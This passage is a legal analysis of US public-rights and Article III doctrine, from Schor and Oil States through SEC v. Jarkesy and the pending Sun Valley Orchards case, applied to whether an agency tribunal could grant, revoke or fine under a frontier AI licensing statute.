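A year later the Court took the flexible approach further. William Schor had complained to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures markets, that his broker had violated federal law. The broker had sued Schor in federal court, claiming that he owed it money on his trading account, but it moved that claim to the commission after Schor insisted that the dispute belonged there. When he lost on both claims, Schor challenged the commission's authority to decide the debt claim.

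In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Schor* (1986), the Court voted seven to two to uphold the commission's power to decide a debt claim, even though the claim arose under state law, like those in *Northern Pipeline*. Justice O'Connor wrote that Schor had waived his personal interest in an independent judge, but that no litigant can waive the protection of the courts' own place in the constitutional system. To decide whether Congress had threatened that place, she weighed how much power the courts kept, how far the agency acted like a court, the origin and importance of the right, and Congress's reasons for using an agency. The commission worked in one narrow field and needed a district court to enforce its orders, and courts reviewed its legal rulings de novo.

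Relying on *Schor* to make every license applicant consent to the tribunal would probably add little protection. Schor had a real choice between a court and the agency, while a developer that refused to consent could not lawfully run its model.

The Court became stricter in *Granfinanciera* (1989). A bankrupt company's trustee sued two firms to recover about $1.7 million in allegedly fraudulent transfers. The firms demanded a jury, and the Court held that they were entitled to one. Brennan followed *Union Carbide* in accepting that a dispute between private parties can involve a public right, but only if the right is closely intertwined with a federal regulatory program that Congress has the power to enact. He found a suit to recover a fraudulent transfer too much like an ordinary contract claim to qualify. Justice Antonin Scalia would have gone back to requiring the government to be a party.

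*Stern v. Marshall* (2011) arose from the bankruptcy of Vickie Lynn Marshall, known as Anna Nicole Smith. Her stepson filed a defamation claim against her, and she counterclaimed that he had wrongly kept her from receiving a gift her late husband had promised. A bankruptcy judge awarded her more than $400 million in compensatory damages and $25 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court held, 5–4, that the judge had no constitutional power to enter a final judgment on her counterclaim, because it arose under state law and did not have to be resolved to rule on the stepson's claim. Chief Justice John Roberts also rejected the argument that the stepson had consented, since he had no other forum in which to recover from her estate. A developer that must accept the tribunal or go without a license could similarly argue that it had not consented.

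Roberts described public rights as claims that derive from a federal regulatory scheme, or that Congress needs an expert agency to resolve in order to achieve a limited regulatory objective. The first description easily fits a dispute over a federal license but not the hospital's negligence claim, and the second would be hard to stretch to cover that claim. Scalia, who joined the opinion, counted at least seven reasons for Roberts's conclusion and complained that something must be seriously wrong with the law in this area. Predictions about how courts would treat a new kind of license have to account for this disorder in the law.

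### Oil States and the canceled patent

Stauffer wanted more money for its data, and its own pesticide registrations were never at risk. In *Oil States*, by contrast, an agency took back patent claims it had already granted.

A patent lets an inventor exclude others from using an invention for a limited time. Since 2012, anyone except the owner has been able to ask the Patent Office to reconsider an issued patent through inter partes review. The two sides exchange evidence and argue before the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, whose members have no life tenure, and the loser may appeal to the Federal Circuit. Oil States Energy Services sued a competitor, Greene's Energy, for infringing its patent on a way to protect wellhead equipment during hydraulic fracturing, and Greene's asked the Patent Office for a review. The district court interpreted the patent in Oil States' favor, but the board found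 the disputed claims unpatentable.

In *Oil States Energy Services, LLC v. Greene's Energy Group, LLC* (2018), seven Justices of the U.S. Supreme Court upheld inter partes review, in which the Patent Office reconsiders its decision to grant a patent. Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that a patent is a "public franchise" because only the government can issue one, and that the decision to issue it is a matter between the government and others, a phrase he took from *Bakelite*. Inter partes review reconsiders that same decision, so he concluded that it involves a public right too. The owner had held the patent from the start subject to the agency's power to cancel it. Thomas compared this to a toll-bridge franchise, which Congress can grant while reserving the power to revoke it.

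History partly supported Oil States. English courts often ruled on the validity of patents in the eighteenth century, and American courts had done so for most of the country's existence. Thomas answered that the Privy Council, a body of royal advisers, could also cancel English patents, and that Congress could choose an agency even though it had chosen the courts before. He also held that the resemblance between the board's hearings and trials did not matter. Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Roberts, dissented. He thought the courts' traditional role protected inventors from officials who answer to political superiors.

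The decision is the strongest precedent for letting a tribunal revoke an AI license, since it covers something a company already holds and has invested in. The first reason for caution is the ground for cancellation. According to *Private Property and Public Franchise* (Golden, 2018), the public right lay in whether to cancel a patent claim for lack of novelty or nonobviousness, which were requirements for issuing the patent in the first place. Revoking a license because the model fails the original safety standards is a similar second look, but revoking it to punish a developer for lying to an inspector is less so.

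The other reason is that revoking a license takes more from its holder than cancelling a patent does. After the cancellation, Oil States could still use its own wellhead technology and lost only the power to stop competitors from using it, whereas a developer must turn off its model if the tribunal revokes its license.

Thomas called the holding narrow. He did not decide whether an agency could hear infringement suits, or whether inter partes review would be valid with no appeal to a court. He also warned against reading the decision to mean that patents are not property under the Due Process and Takings Clauses.

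### What a drafter can use

A drafter who wants to rely on *Oil States* should put the power to revoke into the statute, and into each license, before the first developer receives one. The grounds for revocation should match the standards for granting the license as closely as possible. These provisions would not answer every objection, but they would let the government argue that the developer only ever held a revocable permission.

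The appeal to the D.C. Circuit is also worth keeping. In *Murray's Lessee*, *Union Carbide*, *Schor* and *Oil States*, the Court approved a decision-maker outside Article III where the parties still had some access to an Article III court. That access was very limited in *Union Carbide*, so these cases do not establish how much review a license dispute needs. But none of them approved a licensing system that excluded the courts entirely.

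Because the example statute gives its tribunal all eight decisions, it needs a severability clause, which tells courts to keep the rest of a law in force if they strike down one part. The pesticide law had one. In *Glidden*, Harlan took a similar approach without such a clause, writing that any improper duties, "and not the courts, would fall". With the clause, the tribunal could lose its power to decide the hospital's claim and still rule on licenses.

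These cases leave open some of the most important questions for AI. The Court has not held that permission to operate one's own product is a public right in the way a patent is. Nor has it explained how to apply *Bakelite*'s test to an activity that no official has ever supervised. The seizure in *Murray's Lessee* is a poor precedent for a 14-day emergency suspension, because Curtis justified it by the government's need for revenue. None of the nine cases concerned a fine; the Court has dealt with fines separately, first in *Atlas Roofing* (1977) and then in *Jarkesy*.

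## How courts have separated public from private rights since 2024

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 lets the Secretary of Labor write workplace safety rules. A separate commission decides whether an employer has broken them, and violators can owe civil penalties. Two employers facing such cases argued that the Seventh Amendment entitled them to a jury. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Atlas Roofing Co. v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission* (1977). It held that when Congress creates new public rights by statute, it may assign cases about them to an agency whose proceedings are incompatible with a jury trial.

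A broad reading of that holding would let a licensing tribunal impose every fine in the example statute, because Congress would have created the offense of running an unlicensed model. The SEC relied on much the same reasoning in *Jarkesy* and lost.

### The steps in Jarkesy

George Jarkesy started two investment funds between 2007 and 2010 and raised about $24 million from 120 investors. The SEC accused him and his firm of lying about the funds' strategies and auditor, and of inflating the funds' value to collect larger fees. Until 2010 the SEC had to sue in federal court to fine anyone who was not registered with it. Congress then let it also seek those fines in its own proceedings, which it did with Jarkesy. An administrative law judge issued a first decision in 2014. Six years later the commissioners ordered Jarkesy and the firm to pay $300,000, made the firm give up earnings and barred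 Jarkesy from the industry.

In SEC v. Jarkesy (2024), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that George Jarkesy had a right to a jury. Chief Justice Roberts's opinion began with the remedy, which he called "all but dispositive" on whether the Seventh Amendment applied. The securities laws tie penalties to factors such as culpability, earlier violations and the need for deterrence, and the SEC does not have to give any of the money to victims. Roberts concluded that the penalty was a punishment, which traditionally only courts of law could impose. The example statute's fine of up to $10 million a day would almost certainly count as a punishment too.

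Roberts then compared securities fraud with common-law fraud. Both involve misrepresenting or hiding important facts, and Congress had borrowed the word "fraud" and other legal terms from the common law. The match was not exact. For example, the SEC can fine someone even if no investor lost money. But Roberts thought the relationship was close enough to confirm that this was a suit at common law.

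Jarkesy could still have lost if the claim had involved a public right. Roberts therefore listed the kinds of cases that the political branches have historically been able to decide by themselves: revenue collection, customs, immigration, relations with Indian tribes, public lands, and public benefits, including pensions and patents. In 1909, for example, the Court had let customs officers fine a steamship company under a law against bringing in immigrants with contagious diseases. Securities fraud fits none of these categories. Roberts wrote that the SEC was regulating deals between private people in "a pre-existing market".

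Roberts's list includes patents but not permission to run a business. A developer would also quote his remark about markets, because companies built and sold frontier models for years before anyone proposed licensing them.

Roberts also explained *Granfinanciera*'s allowance for claims "closely intertwined" with a public program. In bankruptcy, creditors compete for the same limited funds, so one decision-maker has to rank their claims together. Otherwise, lower-priority creditors could rush to court and collect first. An AI regulator probably could not use this allowance by arguing that fines and revocations depend on the same facts. A court can decide a suit for a fine separately, even if it ends up disagreeing with the tribunal about whether the developer's safeguards worked.

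### Why Atlas Roofing is still good law

Roberts left *Atlas Roofing* in place because the workplace rules did not come from the common law and resembled "a detailed building code". One rule let employers dig a trench with vertical walls in solid rock, but required a slope of 63 degrees in compacted angular gravel and 26 degrees in loose, rounded sand. An employer could break that rule by a few degrees without deceiving or injuring anyone.

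*Atlas Roofing* remains a precedent, but a weak one. It described public-rights cases as including those in which the government sues to enforce public rights created by statute, a definition Roberts called circular. He also declined to decide whether later cases had overruled *Atlas Roofing*. Justice Byron White, who wrote the decision, had suggested in 1989 that it might no longer be good law. Justice Gorsuch, in a concurrence joined by Justice Thomas, treated it as a departure from American legal traditions.

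Lower courts still have to follow *Atlas Roofing*, so a drafter can rely on it for now. But the example statute should also let the regulator sue for fines in federal court. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting in *Jarkesy*, named several agencies that can seek civil penalties only in their own proceedings, including the workplace safety commission and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. If the Court struck down those proceedings, the agencies could not fine anyone until Congress gave them another way.

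### New rules or an old lawsuit

*Atlas Roofing* remains good law, which leaves a gap in Roberts's account of public rights. Workplace safety is not among his historic categories, yet Congress may let an agency impose fines for safety violations. Appeals courts have dealt with this in two ways, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Two Years After SEC v. Jarkesy* (2026). Some apply what might be called a repackaging test, asking whether Congress has put a common-law claim into a new statute or created requirements that did not exist at common law. Others apply a history test, asking whether the political branches have long controlled the field.

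In *Axalta Coating Systems LLC v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2025), the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, applied the repackaging test to a penalty for a packaging violation. Axalta had given FedEx a can of flammable paint to ship by air, but the lid was loose and the paint spilled. An administrative law judge found that Axalta had broken the rules on packaging hazardous materials and imposed a $1,900 penalty, according to Justia's *Aviation Opinion Summaries*. The Third Circuit held that the agency could impose the penalty itself because the packaging rules were technical instructions with no common-law background, which made the case indistinguishable from *Atlas Roofing*.

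The Fourth Circuit reasoned similarly in *Sligo Creek Center v. U.S. Department of Health & Human Services*, which concerned fines on nursing homes for breaking Medicare's health and safety rules. Congress had written "a detailed series of new requirements" for homes that chose to take part in Medicare. The judges added that the department could fine a home even if no resident was harmed, whereas a common-law plaintiff had to prove actual harm.

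The point about harm is weaker than it seems, because the SEC did not have to show harm either and still lost. The nursing homes' choice is also a poor guide to AI licensing, because a home that leaves Medicare can still treat patients who pay in other ways, while a developer without a license could not lawfully run its model.

Two weeks after *Axalta*, the Third Circuit ruled against the Labor Department in *Sun Valley Orchards*. The federal H-2A visa program lets American farms hire foreign workers for seasonal jobs. A farm's job order sets out the terms of the work and serves as a contract between the farm and its workers. The department had penalized Sun Valley partly for failing to provide the housing and kitchen access its job order required. The court thought the case resembled a suit for breach of contract, so the department's in-house judges could not hear it, as Bloomberg Government's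 *Third Circuit Deals Blow to Labor Judges in Farmworker Case* (2025) reported. The court acknowledged that the program involved immigration, one of Roberts's historic categories, but did not think this allowed the department to decide the case itself.

The two Third Circuit rulings can be reconciled by looking at what each company did. Axalta had broken a packaging safety rule, while Sun Valley had broken promises to particular workers, which people have sued over for centuries.

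Under this test, how Congress and the regulator word the safety standards could decide who hears a case about a fine. A rule that a developer must run a named set of tests before deployment, or store a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) with a specified form of encryption, looks like the trench rule. A duty to "take reasonable care" comes from negligence law, and a ban on misleading the regulator comes from fraud. A drafter who wants the tribunal to impose fines should therefore prefer specific rules. But specific rules for AI can become outdated within months, whereas a general duty of care would still apply to a danger nobody had foreseen.

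### Fields the political branches have long controlled

Bank regulators have fared well under the history test. In *Ortega v. Office of the Comptroller of the Currency*, the regulator of national banks sought civil penalties from two bank officers for "unsafe or unsound" banking and for breaching their fiduciary duties of loyalty and care to the bank. The regulator might have lost under the repackaging test, because fiduciary duty is an old legal idea. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, instead considered the field as a whole, reviewing the history of the major banking laws and Supreme Court references going back to 1903. It concluded that the regulation of federally insured and nationally chartered banks had long belonged exclusively to the political branches, and ruled for the regulator.

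The regulator also won in *Bonan v. Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation*, a similar case against a member of a bank's board, in which the Seventh Circuit examined the history in more detail. The court found that the "unsafe or unsound practice" standard probably came from nineteenth-century state banking laws and so had no common-law roots. Courts of equity enforced fiduciary duties at the founding, but apparently not against bank directors. The Congressional Research Service groups *Bonan* with *Ortega*, though *Bonan* is arguably closer to *Axalta* because the judges looked for old lawsuits that resembled the new claim.

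A history test is much harder to meet in a new field. In June 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026) threw out a penalty against a seller of flavored vapes, partly because the government had not shown a comparable history for public-health rules. Frontier AI has almost no regulatory history. The government would have to describe the field more broadly, perhaps as foreign trade or the control of dangerous technology, while a developer would describe it as ordinary commercial software. Law professor Rachel Bayefsky, in an article that Ramsey quotes, calls this the problem of "too many traditions". A modern practice can plausibly fit several traditions, and the test has no rule for choosing among them.

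### Orders that impose no fine

Before the vape case, the Fifth Circuit had ruled against another agency in a dispute with no penalty. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Intuit, the maker of TurboTax, of deceptive advertising. After proceedings before an administrative law judge, the commission found that the ads were likely to mislead "at least a significant minority of reasonable consumers". It barred Intuit for 20 years from advertising its products or services as free.

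In March 2026, in *Intuit, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*, the Fifth Circuit held that the FTC's case against Intuit had to go to an Article III court. Intuit had no right to a jury, because the FTC's order was an equitable remedy, but the judges noted that Article III extends the judicial power to cases in both "Law and Equity". They reasoned that Congress cannot give an agency a claim that involves a private right, whichever kind of remedy the government wants. They thought the FTC's claim closely resembled traditional suits for deceit and fraud, and that its order was equivalent to an injunction. They distinguished *Atlas Roofing* because a blanket ban on "unfair or deceptive" practices does not resemble a building code.

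The government did not ask the Supreme Court to review the decision, so it remains binding in the Fifth Circuit. Its reasoning has support in *Murray's Lessee*, where Justice Curtis listed suits in equity, along with suits at common law, among the matters that Congress may not take from the courts.

For an AI regulator, *Intuit* matters most for orders to stop running an unlicensed model. Such an order also works like an injunction, and before *Intuit* a drafter might have assumed that leaving out the fine would avoid the problem. The example statute would be easier to defend because it sends appeals to the D.C. Circuit, which does not have to follow the Fifth, and because running a model without a license resembles fraud much less than misleading advertising does. But if the regulator ordered a developer to stop exaggerating its model's safety, the developer could raise almost the same objection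 as Intuit.

### The farm's case at the Supreme Court

The Supreme Court agreed in April 2026 to review the Third Circuit's decision in *Sun Valley Orchards*. The Labor Department had accused the farm of providing unsafe drinking water, housing people in 20-bunk rooms and failing to pay promised wages. An administrative judge ordered the farm to pay more than $550,000 in civil penalties and back wages, and it later went out of business, according to The Highland County Press' *U.S. Supreme Court appears split on migrant labor dispute*.

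The Court limited *Department of Labor v. Sun Valley Orchards, LLC* (2026) to two questions, according to the docket. The first is whether Article III prevents the department from deciding cases to collect money from employers that allegedly broke the terms of employment for H-2A workers and the domestic workers alongside them. The second is whether the visa statute authorizes the department to decide those cases. The Court had not ruled by early December.

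In its *Reply Brief for the Petitioners*, the Department of Justice argues that the case fits two historic categories. The program controls who may enter the country, and it gives employers a privilege, because a farm may bring in these workers only if it accepts federal conditions on pay and housing. The government says officials have long imposed money remedies to enforce both sovereign rights and the conditions of privileges. Its examples include remedies against importers that undervalued their goods, government contractors that broke their contracts and, under a 1792 law, men who failed to report for militia service. The government reads Roberts's "all but dispositive" remark as applying only to the Seventh Amendment step, and it argues that history decides whether a right is public. The Constitutional Accountability Center (2026), a legal advocacy group, adds in support that no one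 has a vested right to take part in the program.

The government seems right that the remedy alone is not decisive under *Jarkesy*. If it were, Roberts would have had no reason to go through the historic categories after finding that the penalty was a punishment. It is less clear that conditions on a privilege form their own historic category. Roberts listed particular subjects, such as customs and public lands, and a general category for privileges could cover a large share of modern regulation.

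According to the Department of Justice, Sun Valley makes both broad and narrow arguments. The broadest is that agencies may not decide any claims or award any remedies that courts traditionally handled. A narrower version would stop agencies from awarding money. The farm also argues that this case belongs in court because it resembles a contract suit, arose away from the border, partly concerns American workers and ends in something like a debt. Its statutory arguments are that Congress must speak clearly before an agency may decide cases about money, and that a power to "impose" penalties is not a power to adjudicate them.

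The farm's concessions may matter more to AI licensing than its objections. According to the government's quotations from its brief, the farm accepts that granting or revoking a privilege usually involves a public right, and that this category covers most adjudication in the executive branch, including decisions on whether to certify an employer for the program. A party's concession does not bind the Court or anyone in a later case. Still, the farm saw no need to deny that agencies may decide who gets a privilege, even while fighting hard against agency adjudication.

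### What the justices asked

At the argument on November 10, several members of the *Jarkesy* majority pressed the government's lawyer, Sarah Harris. Roberts suggested that the government was stretching a broad power beyond its purpose. According to The Highland County Press, Thomas told Harris, "You can't rely on immigration as a basis for this," and Justice Amy Coney Barrett also seemed wary of giving the executive broad power over the program.

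Justice Elena Kagan asked Harris why the government should not always go to court, according to NPR. Harris said that would be catastrophic, because limited resources would leave many violations unpunished. When Sotomayor asked how disruptive the change would be, Harris replied that a rule for all civil penalties would upset programs as varied as Medicare and federal student loans.

The farm's lawyer, Robert Johnson, had trouble defining the limits of his position. Justice Brett Kavanaugh told him that his proposal was "really at war with clarity", and Justice Samuel Alito said it would make for "a hodge-podge opinion". Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson thought Johnson was resisting Congress's plain aim of keeping farms from using foreign workers to undercut American ones. In her closing remarks, Harris said that losing would be a big deal for the government, but that "an even bigger deal would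 be to have a mess".

Questions at argument are an unreliable guide to votes. If the three *Jarkesy* dissenters side with the government, it will need two more justices, and Kavanaugh and Alito look like its best prospects. Both seemed bothered that the farm's argument lacked a clear line, but a justice who wants a clear line could also adopt a rule that sends every civil penalty to court.

### What the ruling could change for AI

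If the government wins because the program concerns immigration, an AI regulator will gain little. A ruling that agencies may enforce the conditions of any federal privilege would help the regulator much more, because a developer's license would be such a privilege. The tribunal might then be able to fine a licensed developer for breaking the license's conditions, but it would have a weaker basis for fining a company that had never applied for a license or accepted its conditions.

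If the farm wins because the department's case resembled a contract suit, in-house enforcement of specific safety rules would probably remain constitutional under *Atlas Roofing*. A developer might call its license conditions a contract, particularly if it had negotiated them, but the conditions would be promises to the government rather than to private workers. If the Court instead held that only judges may award money, the tribunal in the example statute could no longer impose fines. It could still rule on license refusals and revocations, unless the Court also accepted the farm's broadest argument about remedies. A ruling on the visa statute alone would leave the constitutional question open, though it would give Congress a reason to specify which cases the tribunal may decide and what it may order.

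The Congressional Research Service describes two designs that might survive a loss for the government. An agency could make a preliminary finding if the government must prove its case to a jury before it collects, as in *FCC v. AT&T* (2026). Congress could also let the accused company move its case from the agency to a federal court, as bills in the current Congress would allow. A company that kept its case at the agency would then have consented to the agency hearing it. This consent would be more meaningful than the forced choice in *Stern*, because a developer accused of running an unlicensed model could take the dispute over the fine to a judge and jury while the tribunal dealt with its license.

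## Whether permission to train or deploy a model is a public right

The farm in *Sun Valley Orchards* could easily concede that officials decide who gets a privilege, because without the visa program it had no claim to hire foreign workers. A developer denied a license has more grounds to dispute this, because it wants to run software it wrote on computers it owns or rents, and it needed no permission to do so before the licensing law took effect.

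The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether refusing permission to train or deploy a model involves a public right. It would probably hold that it does, at least if the tribunal only decides whether an application meets published safety standards and an Article III court can review the result. The simplest argument for this is that a license is a privilege because it comes from a statute, but that reasoning is too broad because it would apply to anything a statute creates, so a drafter should have other arguments ready.

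### Why a refused license looks like a public right

Suppose the regulator refuses a deployment license because the model failed a cybersecurity test, and the developer challenges the refusal before the tribunal. The dispute is between the developer and the government. Nobody is asking the developer for money, and the license exists only because Congress created it. The dispute therefore fits *Crowell*'s description of a public right quite well.

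Deciding whether to license a model also has little in common with traditional lawsuits, because common-law courts heard complaints about past conduct, not applications for permission to act. A rule requiring a model to resist specified attacks has no more basis in the common law than the trench rule in *Atlas Roofing*.

Licensing has been executive work since the first Congress. A 1790 law required anyone who traded with Indian tribes to get a license from an official and post a $1,000 bond, although the traders used their own goods and money. From 1793, customs collectors licensed ships in the domestic coasting trade, though an owner without a license could often keep sailing and pay higher duties. In 1932, the Court in *Crowell* listed interstate commerce and public health among the subjects that agencies handled, a wider list than Roberts gave in *Jarkesy*. Baude (2020) adds in *Adjudication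 Outside Article III* that the early agencies mostly directed future conduct. The Interstate Commerce Commission's rulings were conclusive when they told a railroad what to do next, but not when they ordered it to pay damages.

*Federal Radio Commission v. General Electric Co.* (1930) also supports the government. Congress had let an appeals court in Washington revise the Federal Radio Commission's licensing decisions and enter whatever decision seemed just. The Supreme Court refused to hear an appeal from that court because it considered the granting and renewal of station licenses "purely administrative", which left no case or controversy for it to decide. Congress then narrowed the appeals court's review, and the Supreme Court began to take such cases. If granting AI licenses is the same kind of work, Congress could not give the whole job to Article III judges. The comparison is imperfect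 because the radio commission had wide discretion to decide what served the public interest, while the example statute entitles an applicant to a license if it meets the standards, which is a narrower question that a court could decide.

*Jarkesy and the End of Political Adjudication* (Kelly, 2025) argues that the public-rights exception has swallowed the rule and that agencies should not try enforcement cases at all, but its reasoning leaves room for licensing. Kelly, a former Wisconsin Supreme Court justice, assigns the future to legislatures, the present to executives and the past to courts. On that account, a court is a poor place to decide whether a model that does not yet exist will be dangerous. Kelly's objection therefore applies much more to fines than to license applications.

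### What the developer had before the law

A developer would answer that these points describe the license but leave out its purpose. On this view, an AI license, unlike a patent, gives its holder no new power but restores a freedom the developer had until Congress took it away. Law & Liberty's *Originalism and Article III Judicial Power* makes this objection, stating that agencies cannot adjudicate common-law rights "such as operating a business", even though the SEC and the FTC regularly do.

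The wording of *Oil States* leaves room for this argument. Golden and Lee read the decision as requiring at least that a public franchise be created by statute and not have existed at common law. AI licenses did not exist in 1789, but people were already free to run their own machines, subject to the law of nuisance and negligence.

The developer can also object that Congress should not be able to turn an activity into a privilege by banning it and then licensing it. Suppose Congress banned the sale of bread without a federal license and required licensed bakers to take all their business disputes to a federal board. If the ban made baking a privilege, the board could decide a baker's suit against a miller over spoiled flour. Congress could use the same method to keep disputes in any trade out of Article III courts.

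Baude leaves this question open, although the legality of much agency adjudication depends on it. On one view, working in a regulated trade is a form of liberty or property, and the government needs a court hearing before taking it away. He warns that this view would have "radical implications for the administrative state". On the opposite view, even an SEC order to stop trading securities takes nothing from the trader, because Congress could have banned all such trading.

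*Jarkesy* makes it hard to treat every regulated market as a privilege. Congress could presumably ban hedge funds, but the SEC still needed a jury to fine a man who ran two of them. Because the case concerned a penalty, it does not settle who may rule on a license.

*Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) suggests that a product's danger affects whether permission to sell it counts as a government benefit, although the case was about taking property without payment, not Article III. The Court had earlier described a license to sell pesticides as a valuable government benefit, for which a company could be expected to give something up. In *Horne*, the government applied the same reasoning to raisin growers, who had to surrender part of their crop in order to sell the rest. Roberts rejected the comparison. "Raisins are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack," he wrote, and selling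 produce in interstate commerce was not a special benefit from the government. A model that can both plan a cyberattack and draft emails resembles the pesticide in its first use and is closer to the raisins in its second.

This gives drafters a reason to base the license on findings about specific dangers. Meeting the example statute's threshold of 10²⁷ operations shows only that a model is large, so Congress should explain in the law why models of that size are hazardous.

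### How far the objection goes

The bread example is less alarming if we separate the baker's two disputes. The dispute over the license is with the government, but the suit over the flour is between two private parties and would involve private rights with or without the ban. To move that suit out of the courts, Congress would have to make the baker give up access to them as a condition of the license, and constitutional law limits what the government may demand in exchange for a benefit. Baude considers the extent of those limits another open question. The answer matters more for fines, where the government might argue that a company accepted the agency's penalties by entering a regulated business.

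A licensing law also takes less away from the courts than the objection implies. Before the law, no court heard disputes about permission to train a model, because nobody needed permission. A developer could, however, have sued for trespass any official who entered its premises and shut down its computers. An appeal to the D.C. Circuit serves much the same purpose, so the objection would be far more serious if Congress removed the appeal.

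Limits on what Congress may ban are another possible safeguard, but they give a developer little help in commercial matters. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, find no fundamental right to technological innovation, so a court would normally ask only whether the restriction was rationally connected to a legitimate aim. A developer would have a better argument if releasing a model counted as speech.

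These replies address the fear that Congress could move any dispute out of court. They are a weaker answer to a company that wants a judge, rather than an official, to decide whether it may keep doing what was lawful last year.

### How scholars draw the line

Baude focuses on the power a tribunal exercises, because holding a hearing is only a procedure. In *The Executive Power to Adjudicate*, a blog post on The Volokh Conspiracy, he imagines a President who listens by telephone to arguments for and against a pardon, but whose decision is still executive. He describes judicial power as the power to bind people and to authorize taking their life, liberty or property. He writes that an agency could traditionally decide on its own whether to grant a license, because that decision took none of these things.

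This answers the question in the regulator's favor, but only if the developer had no liberty or property at stake. If a court decided that it did, the developer would probably still get a fair hearing before officials rather than a judge under current law. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court compared welfare payments to property, which should have required a court hearing under the older rules, but it let officials hold the hearing. Baude notes that the Court later applied the same flexible approach even to traditional forms of liberty. He finds this questionable, but a tribunal could rely on it.

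Harrison (2019), in *Public Rights, Private Privileges, and Article III*, compares the government to an owner. In his view, officials who decide on a privilege are managing the government's own legal interests, and a judge has no more reason to be involved than in a decision to sign a government contract. This is easier to accept for public land than for AI, because the government does not own the developer's chips. But Harrison argues that Congress's ability to create privileges depends on the powers the Constitution gives it, not on Article III, and may be quite broad. A licensing law, he writes, puts the government "in the position of an owner", with a right to exclude people and a power to let them in. His approach gives an AI tribunal the most room, but it is also the most vulnerable to the bread example, since any limit has to come from a part of the Constitution other than Article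 III.

Nelson, whose historical work influenced both of them, puts more weight on the rights a person already has. In *Did I Get Public Rights Wrong?*, he associates judicial power with "core private rights", which nineteenth-century lawyers called vested rights to life, liberty or property. Only a true court could take these away. According to his abstract in Legal History Blog's *Nelson on Vested Rights, Franchises, and Separation of Powers* (2020), agencies could dispose of rights that belonged to the government or to the people collectively.

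On this approach, a company that plans to build a model next year has no vested right to a license, but one that was already selling a model when the law took effect has a stronger case, because it owns the weights and has customers who rely on them. If the regulator refused a license, the company would keep the weights but could do little with them. A drafter can avoid most of this problem by giving existing models a temporary license automatically. The regulator would then have to bring a case to stop one of these models, instead of refusing an application.

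Golden and Lee define private-rights claims by their link to traditional lawsuits. In such a claim, a private party seeks relief for itself from another private party, and state courts would have heard the claim or its historical equivalent in 1789. A dispute over a refused license does not fit this definition. They place it in the government's "operational space", where officials grant rights and benefits, and they expect *Oil States* to cover many modern licenses and registrations. Orders against companies that never applied for a license fall into what they call "enforcement space", where they consider cases hardest to classify.

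Golden and Lee's definition is the easiest to apply because it doesn't require deciding whether running a computer is a liberty or a privilege. But the Supreme Court has since been stricter. In *Jarkesy*, it found a private right even though the government was the plaintiff. A drafter can use Golden and Lee's definition to explain why the tribunal may rule on applications, but should not assume that every case the regulator brings will involve a public right.

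### Tea, exports and exclusive control

In its brief in *Sun Valley Orchards*, the Constitutional Accountability Center proposes another test, under which Congress may use an agency wherever Congress's power is so total that nobody has a vested right to act without the government's approval. The brief's main examples are imports and immigration.

One of the cases it relies on, *Buttfield v. Stranahan* (1904), concerned an 1897 law that barred imports of tea below set standards of purity, quality and fitness for consumption. The Treasury set the standards with advice from a board of tea experts. Officials at the port of New York rejected some of Buttfield's tea and destroyed it when he failed to export it in time. He sued the customs collector for its value. The Supreme Court ruled against him because Congress had complete power over foreign commerce and no individual had "a vested right to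 trade with foreign nations".

The tea law resembles an AI licensing law. Experts helped set a technical standard, officials applied it, and the importer who lost had bought the tea with his own money. His investment did not entitle him to a judge's decision before the officials acted. But the Court's reasoning depended on the fact that the tea was being imported.

Frontier AI inside the United States does not appear to be a field of exclusive government control. A test based only on whether Congress could ban an activity would cover nearly all interstate business, including the securities trading in *Jarkesy*. The Center's own brief notes that the *Jarkesy* majority set immigration penalties apart from "securities markets or interstate commerce more broadly". AI would also fail a test based on long control by the political branches, because it has no such history. The Center was writing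 about farms that chose to join a visa program and did not apply its argument to AI.

The brief also shows how little protection people may have once a court decides that they have no vested right. In *Chae Chan Ping v. United States* (1889), a Chinese resident returned from abroad with a government certificate that had entitled him to re-enter, but Congress had canceled such certificates while he was away. The Court held that the certificate was only a license, and officials kept him out. A developer would have good reason to fear that a court would apply the same reasoning to permission to train or deploy a model.

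Permission to send model weights to a foreign buyer, give customers abroad access to a model, or bring in a foreign model, however, falls within foreign commerce. Justice Thomas repeated the main point of *Buttfield* in his dissent in *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), writing that at the founding nobody had a core private right to import goods. *Buttfield* was about imports, but the Court based its reasoning on trade with foreign nations generally.

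One upload can reach users in every country, which makes it hard to separate export from domestic release. When the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's models in June 2026, Americans lost access too. A regulator might try to defend a purely domestic refusal as an export control. But the Third Circuit refused to accept immigration as a justification in *Sun Valley Orchards*, which suggests that this defense could fail. The Supreme Court may reverse that decision. Until it rules, a drafter would do better to create a separate export license with its own standards, which could survive if a court struck down the domestic one.

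### Radio, reactors, aircraft and drugs

Older licensing systems provide better support for a domestic license, though some resemble AI much more than others.

Radio is the least similar of the four, because two stations that broadcast on the same frequency in the same city ruin each other's signals, while two AI models can run side by side without interfering. Someone therefore has to divide up the spectrum, and federal law lets a licensee use a channel but not own it. Here the government acts like an owner, in Harrison's sense.

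Nuclear power resembles AI more closely in its dangers, but its history is different. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 kept reactors and their fuel in government hands, and Congress opened the industry to private companies under license in 1954. A utility that received a license was entering a field the government had created and controlled, whereas AI developers entered their field before the government did. The nuclear system is more useful as a model of procedure. Mark and Scher note that a company needs permission both to build a reactor and to operate it, which is roughly the distinction between training and deployment.

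Aircraft are a closer analogy. Private inventors had been flying for more than 20 years when Congress passed the Air Commerce Act of 1926, which introduced federal registration and airworthiness checks. Today the Federal Aviation Administration approves an aircraft's design and separately approves a factory to produce it. But aircraft need public airspace, which gives the government a claim that it lacks over a private data center. Federal law gives citizens "a public right of transit" through that airspace, but "public right" there means a right that everyone shares, not one that an agency may adjudicate.

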